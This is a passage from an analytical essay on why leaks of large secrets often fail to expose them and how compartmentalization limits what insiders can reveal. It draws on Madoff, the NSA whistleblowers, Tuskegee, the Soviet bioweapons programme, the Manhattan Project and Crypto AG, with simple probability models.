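Outsiders were also less likely to catch Daihatsu by chance. Checking a crash test means buying a car and destroying it, and a single crash may not reveal that the company had prepared its own test car differently. Checking Volkswagen's emissions took only portable equipment and a long drive. Those outside measurements put pressure on a Volkswagen insider to speak, whereas Daihatsu's exposure began with an insider's report about one kind of test. Within eight months, the resulting investigation had found irregularities going back 34 years.

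## Leaks that do not lead to exposure

At Daihatsu, one whistleblower's report was enough to expose the cheating. Hagen thinks Grimes is wrong to assume in his model that every leak has this effect, and several well-documented cases support Hagen. People have described large secrets to officials, legislators and newspapers, often accurately and sometimes for years, without stopping what they described.

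### Five steps

A leak exposes a secret only if it reaches someone with the power to act, and that person believes it, can prove it, and acts. At the smoke-alarm firm, the test engineer told only her husband, who had no power to order a recall. The clerk wrote to the safety regulator, but an official filed her letter with forty others.

If leaks occur at a rate of L per year, and a share q of them lead to action, exposure occurs at a rate of L × q. The chance that the secret lasts t years is then

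S(t) = exp(−L × q × t).

Suppose L is 0.5, or one leak every two years, and one leak in five leads to exposure. The secret then has an 82% chance of surviving two years, compared with 37% if every leak led to exposure. On average, the first leak comes after two years and exposure after ten, so someone outside the circle knows the secret for about eight years before it is exposed.

No step has to be very unlikely for q to be this low. If a leak has an 80% chance of reaching someone with power, who then has a 70% chance of believing it, a 60% chance of being able to prove it, and a 60% chance of acting, q is about 20%.

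The rates of 0.1% to 1% a year estimated for ordinary wrongdoing count only leaks that led to exposure, so multiplying them by q, the share of leaks that lead to exposure, would adjust for failed leaks twice. If p is 0.2% by that measure and q is 20%, each insider's chance of telling someone in a given year is about 1%.

The formula also treats leaks as independent, but one leak can affect how people receive the next. If officials ignore any single report but always act on a second, the secret in the example has a 74% chance of lasting two years. An official who has dismissed one report may also dismiss the next more easily.

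Officials often have good reason to be sceptical of accusations. Suppose the clerk's letter is the only true one of the regulator's 41, so that a letter picked at random has a 2.4% chance of being true. Suppose also that half of all honest accusers can enclose a forged test sheet as evidence, while only one false accuser in a hundred can produce a convincing imitation. A letter that comes with a test sheet then has a 56% chance of being true. The sheet matters less if the regulator can buy an alarm and test it with smoke.

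False leaks make q hard to estimate. Hagen mentions that E. Howard Hunt, one of the Watergate conspirators, confessed on his deathbed to a minor part in President Kennedy's assassination, and that the confession did not change the official account. He does not claim that the confession was true. If it was false, the case is not evidence that true leaks fail to expose secrets. Warnings that later proved correct are better evidence.

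### Six complaints about Bernard Madoff

Bernard Madoff, a New York financier, claimed to be trading shares and options for his clients, but was running a Ponzi scheme, paying withdrawals out of other clients' deposits. Few people needed to know about the fraud. A jury convicted five of his former employees in 2014, and several other people, including his deputy Frank DiPascali, pleaded guilty. This suggests there were probably one or two dozen insiders at most.

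Outsiders noticed that his results made no sense and told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. Most of them had worked this out from public information, so their complaints were not leaks. But the SEC still had to believe the complaints, prove them and act on them, so the case is a good test of the later steps.

H. David Kotz, the SEC's inspector general, investigated why the SEC had failed to uncover Madoff's fraud. In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), he told senators that the agency had received six substantive complaints about Madoff between June 1992 and December 2008. It had carried out three examinations and two investigations but never checked with an independent party whether Madoff was trading at all.

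The most persistent complainant was Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst in Boston. According to The Washington Times (2009), he told a congressional panel that he had needed four hours to see that Madoff's business was a fraud, and had then spent nearly a decade trying to interest the SEC. He submitted versions of his complaint, the most detailed the SEC received, in 2000, 2001 and 2005. The last listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely".

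Others had reached similar conclusions. A hedge fund manager wrote in 2003 that nobody could reproduce Madoff's returns with the strategy he described. In 2004 SEC examiners came across another firm's internal emails explaining step by step why he could not be trading the options he claimed, since the exchanges did not handle enough of them and he could not conceivably have found a private counterparty. An anonymous investor who had withdrawn more than $5 million complained in 2005. A "concerned citizen" complained in 2006, and added in 2008 that Madoff kept two sets of records, one of them on a computer he always carried. Of these complaints, the concerned citizen's is the most likely to have come from an insider.

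The SEC's staff missed the fraud partly because they were looking for something else. In 1992 they suspected an associate of Madoff's of running a Ponzi scheme and made sure the associate's customers got their money back. According to Kotz, they seem not to have considered that Madoff might be repaying those customers with other clients' money. In 2004 and 2005 two SEC offices conducted almost identical examinations, unaware of each other until Madoff told one of them. Both teams were relatively inexperienced and concentrated on whether he was trading ahead of his clients' orders.

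They also failed to follow up when they were close to proof. One team drafted a request for independent trading data but never sent it, because the data would take too long to review. In the other examination, a financial institution replied that Madoff's account had no activity in the period in question. An assistant director decided that this needed no follow-up, and the examiners testified that they had never seen the reply. In the investigation after the 2005 complaint, staff learned that Madoff had held no options on a date they had asked about, and again did not follow up.

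Checking would have been easy. Madoff gave examiners the number of his account at the Depository Trust Company, which handles securities for financial firms, and assumed that they would call it on Monday and catch him. According to Talking Points Memo, he told Kotz that he had thought it was "the end game, over", but nobody called. Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff* reports that in January 2005, a statement for just one of the funds that invested through him listed $2.5 billion of shares in large American companies. The depository's records showed that he held less than $18 million of such shares in total.

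Kotz found no evidence that personal or financial ties had influenced the SEC staff. Disbelief seems to have been a bigger problem. According to NBC New York's *Madoff*, Madoff recalled that SEC investigators had found it "inconceivable" that he was running a Ponzi scheme. One branch chief, who had taken an instant dislike to Markopolos, declined to pick up the thick file that Markopolos offered. Many private firms read the same warning signs correctly and decided not to invest, but they had no authority to demand Madoff's records.

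A failed investigation can also leave a secret safer than no investigation would. The SEC's examinations missed Madoff's fraud, and he told hesitant potential clients that the agency had examined him, which encouraged more of them to invest.

All six complaints could plausibly fail even if each had some chance of leading to action. If each had an independent 20% chance, all six would fail 26% of the time, compared with less than 2% of the time if each had a 50% chance. But Madoff's scheme is famous because it lasted so long, so the SEC probably did worse with him than with fraudsters in general.

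During the 2008 financial crisis, Madoff's clients asked to withdraw about $7 billion that he didn't have. He confessed to his sons that December, and they reported him.

### The people who spoke before Snowden

Unlike most of Madoff's critics, several people who warned about the NSA's surveillance had extensive inside knowledge. Bill Binney had worked at the agency for nearly three decades, according to Illinois Public Media's *Before Snowden*. A few weeks after the 11 September 2001 attacks, he discovered that it was collecting information on Americans without a court order, using software he had created. He and two colleagues left and took their concerns to congressional committees. Binney says nobody believed them because they had no documents.

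Thomas Drake, who was still at the NSA, complained to the agency and to Congress. When that had no effect, he showed unclassified information to a newspaper reporter. FBI agents raided both men's homes in 2007, and prosecutors charged Drake under the Espionage Act. He faced up to 35 years in prison. The case fell apart in 2011, days before the trial, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. By then he had spent tens of thousands of dollars on lawyers, and his former colleagues were avoiding him.

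Hagen also cites Mark Klein, an AT&T technician who alleged in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Newspapers reported his claim and Congress looked into it, but little changed. Hagen concludes that Snowden succeeded in 2013 because he brought proof.

Hagen somewhat overstates how little notice people took before then. President George W. Bush had publicly confirmed in December 2005 that the NSA was intercepting some Americans' international communications without warrants. Binney had left the NSA years before PRISM began, so he was describing the same kind of surveillance but not that programme. The earlier disclosures show that Grimes was wrong to treat Snowden's as the first of its kind, although they do not prove that PRISM itself had leaked.

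Partial disclosures can even make it harder to interest people in the rest. In March 2013, Type Investigations (2013) published an article by the journalist Tim Shorrock about Binney, Drake and two of their colleagues, which focused on waste and fraud in a failed NSA contract. In *The NSA Four*, Shorrock recalls that an editor elsewhere had rejected the subject as "an old story" six months before Snowden's revelations drew worldwide attention.

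Snowden's documents allowed journalists to judge the programmes without relying on his word. Binney knew the software intimately, but a senator who heard an official deny his account had no easy way to tell which of them was right. Similarly, Hagen points out that in Watergate the secret informant known as Deep Throat was not enough to bring down President Nixon, and that many of the crimes might never have been widely accepted as fact without the White House tapes.

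George Ellard, the NSA's inspector general, thought Snowden should have come to him, and said the agency could perhaps have explained to Snowden what he had misunderstood. His comment suggests that an internal complaint would have ended with an explanation instead of an investigation.

### Buxtun's two attempts

The Tuskegee syphilis study allows a cleaner comparison because the same person first failed to stop it and later succeeded. In 1966, while still at the Public Health Service, Buxtun wrote to officials at the Centers for Disease Control to object to the study. According to Alabama Public Radio (2024), they summoned him to Atlanta in 1967 and reprimanded him for impertinence. They repeatedly rejected his complaints and his call to treat the men.

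Buxtun left the service and went to law school. In 1972 he gave documents about the study to Edith Lederer, an Associated Press reporter, who passed them to her colleague Jean Heller. Heller's story appeared on 25 July and led to congressional hearings and a class-action lawsuit. The study soon ended, 40 years after it began.

Peter Buxtun first complained about the Tuskegee syphilis study to people who already knew about it, so his complaint was not a leak. They believed his account but did not think the study was wrong. The American Scholar's *Tuskegee Truth Teller* notes that very few other employees of the Public Health Service objected either. The important change came in 1972, when he went to someone outside the profession.

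Unlike the documents Snowden leaked, the Tuskegee doctors' results had been published in medical journals, so a determined reporter could have found most of the evidence without Buxtun. Heller used Buxtun's papers to work out where to look, and the published articles made denial impossible.

Going to the press did not guarantee exposure. A group of Black professionals that included Bill Jenkins, another Public Health Service employee, wrote an editorial condemning the study and sent it to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. Neither paper acted on it, according to the historian Susan Reverby, whom Hagen cites. A file of documents gives a reporter more to investigate than an editorial, which mainly states an opinion. Luck probably also mattered, since Buxtun happened to know Lederer from San Francisco.

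### A banned weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff

In both American cases, people could eventually go to a free press, a risk the Soviet biological weapons programme did not face at home. The programme violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in March 1975 and bans the development and production of these weapons. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded the programme, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization.

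Estimates of Biopreparat's staff vary. *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret* (Urban, 1993) gives 25,000. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, told Congress in 1998 that it had about 32,000 staff and that the whole programme had over 60,000 (*Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*). *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives about 40,000 for Biopreparat, including about 9,000 scientists and engineers.

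The first serious suspicions came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) describes how the news reached the West. That October, a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt reported a germ accident with thousands of deaths, while an émigré told American intelligence that 40 to 60 people had died. The CIA decided at first that it had too little evidence to blame a weapon.

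The rumours did lead analysts back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring, where they found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site in the city. In March 1980 an American intelligence committee concluded that there was a "high probability" of an active weapons programme there, according to the U.S. State Department's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*. The State Department dissented. It agreed that the accident involved biological weapons stocks, but saw too little evidence that the site was still producing such weapons.

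Most of the American government therefore believed the story within a year, but could not prove it to anyone else. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat and kept investigators out of the city. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to examine the evidence, was unconvinced, partly because much of it was second-hand. The United States was also accusing Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain", a charge that later proved unsubstantiated. As late as 1989, Meselson told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

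Meselson changed his mind once he could check the evidence himself. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth to President George H. W. Bush in February 1992 and to the public that May. Meselson's team then visited the city, where they saw autopsy slides with the typical damage from inhaled anthrax and mapped where the victims had been. In *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), published fifteen years after the outbreak, they showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the military site.

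#### Two defectors

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's main research institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989 while on a business trip. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed that the programme was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. Alibek followed in the autumn of 1992. In his memoir, *Biohazard*, he writes that he gave American officials their first comprehensive picture of the programme.

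Pasechnik told Urban that nobody had directly explained his institute's purpose to him. He worked out the programme's aims from top-secret papers, and learned only after defecting that the work broke a treaty. He still counts as an insider, because the British officers who questioned him knew what the treaty banned and could recognize the breach from what he told them.

Remarkably, no one like Pasechnik had come forward earlier. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that Biopreparat had between 1,000 and 2,000 experts on deadly pathogens. If only 1,000 people were insiders from March 1975 until Pasechnik defected, they accumulated about 14,600 insider-years. If p had been above 0.02% a year, the chance of such a long silence would have been less than 5%. This limit is a fifth of the lowest rate that seemed plausible for ordinary wrongdoing.

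The count of experts comes from late in the programme. If the average over the whole period was half as large, the limit would double but still be low. The low limit reflects a lack of opportunity as much as loyalty, since Soviet weapons scientists could rarely travel and had no independent newspapers or courts. It also excludes people who told friends at home. The same number of insiders in a freer country would probably have produced a leak much sooner.

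The public learned of the defections much later than the governments did. Urban's January 1993 article was the first in the British press to name Pasechnik, more than three years after his arrival. Alibek testified to Congress in 1998, more than five years after his own arrival.

Even an official admission may not settle the matter permanently. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that high-level Russian officials under Vladimir Putin have gone back to calling the Soviet programme purely defensive. The government's records remain classified, so outsiders depend largely on what Biopreparat's former staff have told them.

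### Why some disclosures worked

The table compares seven attempts to reveal these secrets.

| Attempt | Access to the secret | Evidence offered | Recipient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markopolos, 2000–2005 | None | Analysis of public information | SEC | No proper check for a Ponzi scheme |
| Binney, after 2001 | Created the software | His own account | Congressional committees | Not believed |
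| Snowden, 2013 | NSA contractor | Top-secret documents | Journalists | Worldwide exposure |
| Buxtun, 1966–67 | Health service employee | Ethical objections | Officials responsible for the study | Reprimand |
| Buxtun, 1972 | Former employee | Documents | Associated Press | Study ended |
| Sverdlovsk émigrés, 1979–80 | Mostly second-hand | Rumours | Newspaper and US intelligence | Suspicion, but no proof |
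| Pasechnik, 1989 | Institute director | His own detailed account | British intelligence | Private protests and later visits |

Documents helped most when the recipient had no other way to check the claims. They were decisive for Snowden, but Pasechnik was convincing without them because intelligence officers could question him for as long as they liked and already had suspicions because of Sverdlovsk. The SEC's staff had written evidence that Madoff's trades did not exist but failed to act on it.

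Good access made an insider's account more credible, but Binney's access was not enough. Corroboration could make up for weak access, as when satellite images supported the émigrés' second-hand reports.

The choice of recipient probably mattered most. Buxtun's two attempts are the best evidence for this, though his second also benefited from documents and growing public concern about medical research. An ideal recipient can check a claim, has no stake in the secret and wants to know whether the claim is true. The SEC could check the claims it received and had no known stake, but its staff weren't curious enough.

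### When it is enough to tell a rival

An agreement between states may not need public exposure to work. If one party privately learns that the other is cheating, it can demand inspections, prepare its defences or stop keeping its own side of the bargain. It doesn't have to convince a jury, a newspaper or a cautious scientist like Meselson. In the earlier example, removing the need for proof raises q from 20% to about 34%, which lowers the secret's chance of lasting two years from 82% to 71%. A government considering cheating also has to worry about leaks it may never hear about.

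The Soviet case gives this argument some support. Pasechnik's information led to action long before the public knew his name. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) describes how the British and American ambassadors delivered a private protest in Moscow on 14 May 1990, less than seven months after Pasechnik defected. Within three weeks, the American secretary of state had raised the matter with the Soviet foreign minister, and President Bush with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. British and American experts first visited Biopreparat's sites in January 1991.

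But the violation continued. In January 1990, when the Soviet foreign ministry suggested a little more openness, the defence minister objected that this would contradict everything the country had said, and the ministry backed down the next day. That August the foreign minister assured the Americans that his country had no biological weapons. Alibek says the Soviets hid what evidence they could during the 1991 visits, and foreign inspectors had still not entered the military's own sites when he testified in 1998. Yeltsin banned the programme in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. But Urban reports that the British and American foreign ministers wrote privately to their Russian counterpart that August that parts of it seemed to be continuing without Yeltsin's knowledge.

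Secrecy also made it easier for the West to delay. Bush did not mention the programme when he met Gorbachev in Malta in December 1989. The Berlin Wall had fallen a few weeks earlier, and Bush had Germany's future and Gorbachev's weakening position to consider. He would have found it harder to stay silent if the public had known. When a secret is leaked only to a government, enforcement is left to that government, which may have other priorities.

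Fifteen months passed between Pasechnik's defection and the first visit. That delay matters less for a weapons programme that runs for decades than for a project that needs only a year.

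## How compartmentalization limits what a leak reveals

A leak can also fail to expose a secret because the person who talks knows too little. If the clerks at the smoke-alarm firm had typed up the test results without knowing they were false, one of them could have described her whole job to a diligent regulator, and the alarms would have stayed on sale. *Compartmentalization* means dividing knowledge so that each participant learns only what their task requires. It reduces the number of insiders without changing the number of participants, and it limits what the other participants can reveal.

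Armies and intelligence services divide knowledge with need-to-know rules, which let even people with a high rank or a security clearance see a document only if their job requires it. They also keep teams apart so that nobody hears about another team's work over lunch, as one engineer did at the alarm firm. Some add a cover story, a false but plausible account of the work, because people who already have an explanation are less likely to look for another. Biopreparat, for instance, passed for a civilian organization.

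Ordinary firms divide knowledge too, usually without meaning to hide anything. At the alarm firm, 61 of the 70 participants thought the alarm worked, because the people who solder and box alarms don't normally see test results. An outsider therefore can't infer much from employees knowing little about each other's work.

### Sixty participants and eight insiders

Suppose a secret project has 60 participants and lasts two years. Each person who knows its purpose has a 1% chance per year of exposing it through a leak, the top of the range that seemed plausible for ordinary wrongdoing. If all 60 know, there are 120 insider-years, and the chance of exposure is 1 − 0.99^120, or 70%. If only eight know, there are 16 insider-years, and the chance drops to 15%.

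That second figure assumes that the other 52 participants can't reveal anything, which is too generous to the organizers. A technician who doesn't know what a machine is for can still mention where it is, who ordered it and how much power it uses. Suppose each of the 52 lets slip a fragment like this at a rate of 1% a year, and that one fragment in ten gives the secret away. Each of them then adds a risk of 0.1% a year, and the chance that the secret survives is

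0.99^16 × 0.999^104 ≈ 0.77,

so the chance of exposure is 23%. The 52 participants together add about as much risk as five more insiders would.

The result depends heavily on how revealing the fragments are.

| Who knows, and what the others can reveal | Chance of exposure in two years |
|---|---|
| All 60 know the purpose | 70% |
| 8 know, and the others can reveal nothing | 15% |
| 8 know, and one fragment in ten gives the secret away | 23% |
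| 8 know, and one fragment in three gives it away | 40% |
| 8 know, and it takes any two fragments to give it away | 39% |

The last row assumes that every fragment reaches the same listener. One fragment alone is then harmless, but there is a 28% chance that at least two will leak within the two years. Regulators and intelligence services therefore benefit from keeping reports that seem to lead nowhere, and from keeping them in one place. The two SEC offices that examined Madoff at the same time, unaware of each other, kept their information separate.

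Telling fewer people the whole secret also has limited benefit. Going from 60 insiders to eight lowers the risk from 70% to 23%, but going from eight to four lowers it only to about 17%, because most of the remaining risk comes from people who know only fragments.

If p is only 0.1% a year, the bottom of the plausible range, and the rate of fragments is lowered to match, the first three figures in the table become 11%, 1.6% and 2.6%. Compartmentalization then makes little difference in absolute terms, because the secret is fairly safe without it.

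The example also uses the same leak rate for the eight insiders as for the 60, but the rates may differ. Organizers who tell only eight people can choose the most loyal. They can also avoid telling innocent bystanders, who do much of the leaking, judging by exposed scandals and workplace frauds. On the other hand, a participant who discovers the truth after being deceived for years has a grievance and no guilt, and may be unusually willing to talk.

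### Secrecy against efficiency

Telling participants less helps keep a project secret, but people who can't discuss their work can't coordinate it or correct each other's mistakes. Economists and network theorists have modelled this trade-off, mostly for criminal and terrorist groups, to help the authorities predict how much a captured member will know.

*How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2008) models cooperation among criminals, who can't take each other to court. In the model, a member can make himself more trustworthy by giving a colleague incriminating information about himself, since the colleague can then punish him if he stops cooperating. But if the authorities catch the colleague, they get the information too.

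Suppose each member independently has a 10% chance of being caught directly. If Ann and Bob hold information about each other, the authorities can reach Ann by catching either of them, so her risk rises to 19%. If she instead gives information about herself to one of two members who hold information about each other, the authorities can reach her by catching any of the three, and her risk is 27%.

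Baccara and Bar-Isaac derive an exact result from this reasoning in a corollary in their 2006 draft. If the number of members is even and all are equally likely to be detected, the best structure in which every member has shared information with someone is a set of "binary cells", pairs whose members hold information about each other and nobody else. But if the members care enough about the future, they will cooperate without any threat, and it is better for them to share nothing.

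Pairs stop being the best structure when some members are much easier to catch than others. The draft gives an example with four members, in which each link adds 1 to the organization's payoff and each detection subtracts 2. Two members have a 25% chance of being caught, and the other two have a higher chance, β. If β is at most 7/16 (about 44%), two pairs are best. Above that, both of the riskier members should share their information with one of the safer ones. The members the police are most likely to catch then know nothing that incriminates anyone else, while those at the centre know a great deal.

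The draft also shows that spreading surveillance evenly can be a mistake. In some cases, the authorities can reduce cooperation by ignoring one member and watching the others equally. The members then find it best to organize around the unwatched member, and this hierarchy works less well than pairs would have. This is hard to apply in practice, since the criminals must know whom the police are ignoring, and the police must stick to the plan.

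#### When everyone has to be connected

A group split into isolated pairs could sell drugs, but the pairs couldn't build a machine together. *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks* (Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers, 2009) studies networks in which every member must be able to reach every other, directly or through intermediaries.

In their simplest scenario, one member, chosen at random, is exposed. Each of that member's contacts is then exposed too with probability x, the chance of detecting a link. Secrecy is the share of the network that can expect to stay hidden. Efficiency is

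n(n − 1) / T,

where n is the number of members and T is the sum of the distances between all of them, counting each pair in both directions. It equals 1 if everyone talks directly to everyone else, and falls as messages have to pass through more people. The best network is the one with the highest product of secrecy and efficiency.

Nasution and Elfida (2013), in *Terrorist Network*, state the result as two lemmas. If x is at most one-half, a network in which everyone talks to everyone does at least as well as any other connected network. If x is at least one-half, the same is true of a star, in which all communication goes through one central person. The formulas give these values for ten members.

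| Chance of detecting a link | Network | Secrecy | Efficiency | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Everyone talks to everyone | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 20% | Star | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| 80% | Everyone talks to everyone | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| 80% | Star | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

When links are easy to detect, a star network does best because every member except the central one has only one contact. But its secrecy depends on the central member staying hidden. If each link has an 80% chance of being detected, exposing an ordinary member of a ten-person star reveals 18% of the network on average, and exposing the central member reveals 82%.

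The threshold of one-half depends on multiplying secrecy by efficiency, which gives them equal weight. An organization that cared more about secrecy would switch to the star sooner. The result also assumes that everyone is equally likely to be exposed. Lindelauf and his co-authors found that if the risk depends on a member's position, the best network looks more like a wheel or a reinforced ring.

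There is little evidence on whether real groups behave this way. Nasution and Elfida cite the network behind the Bali bombing, where the members of the bomb-making team were all linked to each other, as were the members of the support team, and a command team visited both. That fits the idea of close-knit groups with a few connecting people, but it is only one network, and it became known because it carried out an attack.

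Both theories model how much the authorities learn after catching someone, not how likely a member is to talk voluntarily. Their most useful lesson for a secret project is that when its parts must fit together, someone has to connect them, and that person can reveal far more than the other members.

### The Manhattan Project

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project from September 1942, considered compartmentalization central to its security. His rule was that people should know everything they needed for their own jobs and nothing else. At the project's peak in 1944, most of its nearly 129,000 workers were building or running enormous plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington. Many of the young women at the controls in Oak Ridge spent their shifts keeping dial needles within a set range, unaware that they were separating uranium.

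Nobody counted how many people knew the Manhattan Project's purpose. Life magazine estimated in August 1945 that only a few dozen had understood the whole project, and perhaps a thousand others had known it had anything to do with atoms. That estimate is probably too low, because hundreds of scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico knew they were designing a bomb, and so did many people at other sites. But even 3,000 people would have been only about 2% of the workforce.

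Some of the other 98% did talk. According to the army's official history, security officers investigated more than 1,500 cases of someone passing classified information to an unauthorized person. If about 100,000 people worked on the project over those two years, that is roughly 0.75% per participant per year, not far below the 1% assumed in the example. The true rate must have been higher, since the officers would not have heard about every careless remark.

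If one in ten of those fragments had given the secret away, it would have come out about 150 times. The share must have been far smaller, at least among the people who heard them. A nuclear physicist might have thought of atomic bombs on hearing that the plant in Tennessee took in trainloads of material and seemed to ship nothing out, but a neighbour would have found this odd without having any reason to suspect a bomb.

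#### What the newspapers printed

In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked American editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy or atom-splitting. Compliance was voluntary, and many journalists learned from the request that the subject was sensitive.

In March 1944 the *Cleveland Press* published an article by John Raper, who had been on holiday in New Mexico. He described a forbidden city near Santa Fe and named its director, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. He also repeated local rumours about its purpose, which ranged from explosives to a beam that could stop German aircraft engines. That August the radio commentator Arthur Hale told a national audience about atom-splitting research and its possible use in explosives.

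These disclosures were serious, but the bomb stayed secret. Raper identified the right place and the right man but had no reliable account of the project's purpose. Hale came close to describing the purpose, though he had no proof. The government could also ask other journalists not to follow up, which would be much harder in peacetime. The public learned about the bomb on 6 August 1945, when President Truman announced that the United States had dropped one on Hiroshima.

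If the Manhattan Project had 1,000 insiders from the spring of 1943 until August 1945, it accumulated about 2,300 insider-years. If each insider had had more than a 0.13% chance per year of leaking enough to expose the bomb to the public, the secret would have had less than a 5% chance of lasting. With 3,000 insiders, that limit falls to about 0.04%. A low rate isn't surprising, because the insiders were at war with a common enemy and mostly believed in the work.

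#### What Moscow knew

The United States failed to keep the atomic bomb secret from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with a group of British scientists, gave his Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old American physicist, offered to spy for the Soviets while visiting New York in October 1944. David Greenglass, an army machinist whose workshop made parts for experiments on the bomb, passed sketches to the Soviets through his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg.

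An outsider can turn a participant into an insider, as happened with Greenglass. He later testified that he hadn't known what Los Alamos was for until his wife visited him in November 1944 and told him. She had heard it from Rosenberg. Compartmentalization had kept Greenglass ignorant of the project's purpose, but a rival intelligence service already knew enough to explain it to him and tell him what to look for.

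Three spies in 2,300 insider-years is about 0.13% per insider per year. This is a rough minimum, because there were other Soviet sources and possibly some that nobody has found. At that rate, the chance of at least one leak to a rival within 2.3 years would be 95% for a project with 1,000 insiders and 14% for a project with 50.

The two audiences differed so much partly because the spies didn't want to inform the public. They acted largely out of sympathy with the Soviet Union, and each could help it by telling one contact. Soviet scientists could understand what they received and compare Fuchs's account of the bomb with Hall's, and they didn't need to convince anyone else.

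The rival may also know more than senior officials in the government keeping the secret. Truman received his first full briefing on the bomb on 25 April 1945, nearly two weeks after he became president. When he told Stalin at Potsdam that July that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, Stalin showed no surprise. The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the plutonium bomb in August 1949. Fuchs did not confess until January 1950, so for more than four years the Americans had been protecting the design from their main rival, which already had it.

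### Crypto AG

The Swiss firm Crypto AG sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries while the CIA and the BND, the West German intelligence service, secretly owned it. The fullest public account is Greg Miller's *The intelligence coup of the century* (2020), a Washington Post investigation based on internal histories by both agencies and interviews with former employees. Both histories reflect the point of view of the operation's architects, so they may overstate its success.

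The firm's founder, Boris Hagelin, had cooperated with American intelligence since 1951. At first he only restricted which countries could buy his best machines. In 1967 the company launched an electronic model whose inner workings the NSA had designed. The rigged machines' output looked random but followed patterns the NSA could exploit. Friendly governments got secure versions. In June 1970 the CIA and the BND agreed to buy the company for about $5.75 million, and a law firm in Liechtenstein hid their names.

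#### Who knew

When the agencies took over, only one member of the new board, Sture Nyberg, knew that the CIA was involved. The company had more than 180 employees at the time and over 250 a few years later. Most of them took part in the operation without being insiders, because they believed that they were making and selling secure equipment. Miller writes that many travelled the world selling or servicing rigged machines without knowing that this put them in danger.

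Many more people knew outside the firm, including the officers who ran the operation in two countries and the codebreakers who designed the weaknesses. Several other European intelligence services had discovered Hagelin's earlier arrangement themselves or learned of it from the Americans. According to SecurityWeek, Swiss intelligence knew from 1993 that foreign services were behind the company. No reliable total exists, so the case can't provide a value for p, but it does show that a count of insiders has to include the sponsors as well as people at the firm.

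#### The engineers who noticed

The employees who understood the machines were the most likely to discover the secret. Peter Frutiger, an engineer, had long suspected that the firm was working with German intelligence. He made several trips to Damascus to deal with Syrian complaints and apparently fixed the weaknesses in Syria's machines without permission. The NSA noticed that it could no longer read Syria's diplomatic messages. Heinz Wagner, the chief executive, knew about the operation and fired Frutiger in 1977. According to Miller, the CIA was furious because it would have preferred to keep Frutiger on the payroll and quiet.

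The following year Wagner hired Mengia Caflisch, an electrical engineer who had worked in the United States as a radio-astronomy researcher. NSA officials worried that she was "too bright to remain unwitting". She and a colleague, Juerg Spoerndli, soon began testing the firm's products. They concluded that they could break the cipher of one model by comparing just 100 characters of an encrypted message with the original.

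Caflisch later designed a cipher that the NSA feared it could not break. The firm had built 50 machines with it before management found out. Managers then put the weak cipher back into the rest of the production run and sold the first 50 machines to banks.

Wagner eventually told some of the researchers that the company was not entirely free to do what it wanted. They took this to mean that the German government was restricting the company's technology. This partial admission seems to have calmed them, although it confirmed much of what they had suspected. The engineers could work out from the machines that something was wrong, but not who owned the company.

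#### Partial disclosures

In March 1992 Iran arrested Hans Buehler, a Crypto salesman, and held him for nine months. He knew nothing about the operation, but the interrogations made him suspect the Iranians knew more about his employer than he did. After his release he began talking to Swiss journalists. In 1994 he appeared in a television report that also featured Frutiger, whose identity the programme concealed. Wagner's successor, Michael Grupe, went on television to deny charges he knew were true, and the CIA's history credits him with possibly saving the operation.

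In December 1995 the *Baltimore Sun* reported that NSA staff had met Crypto executives in the 1970s to discuss machine design. The visitors had posed as consultants from another company but given their real names, which a Crypto employee wrote down. By then, at least half a dozen countries had cancelled or suspended their contracts. Iran, however, started buying again almost immediately.

These disclosures are examples of leaks that did not expose the secret. A fired engineer and a salesman with a grievance accused the company on television, a chief executive denied it, and customers had no document to show who was right. The BND decided the risk was too great and left in the early 1990s, but the CIA bought its share and continued the operation until it sold off the company's assets in 2018.

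In February 2020, the Washington Post and broadcasters in Germany and Switzerland exposed the operation by publishing findings from the agencies' own histories. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2020) wrote in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* that people had long known about the rigged machines and that only the documents were new. He is right about the rigging, which the press had described 25 years earlier. But the ownership was a separate secret known to fewer people, and nobody had shown the public its extent until 2020.

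The operation lasted nearly 50 years from the purchase to full exposure, but only about 24 before some former employees accused the company on television. How long the secret lasted therefore depends on whether one counts to the accusations or to the full exposure. The Soviet Union and China had suspected the firm's Western links all along and never bought its machines, so here too the secret failed first against the most capable rivals.

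### What divided knowledge costs

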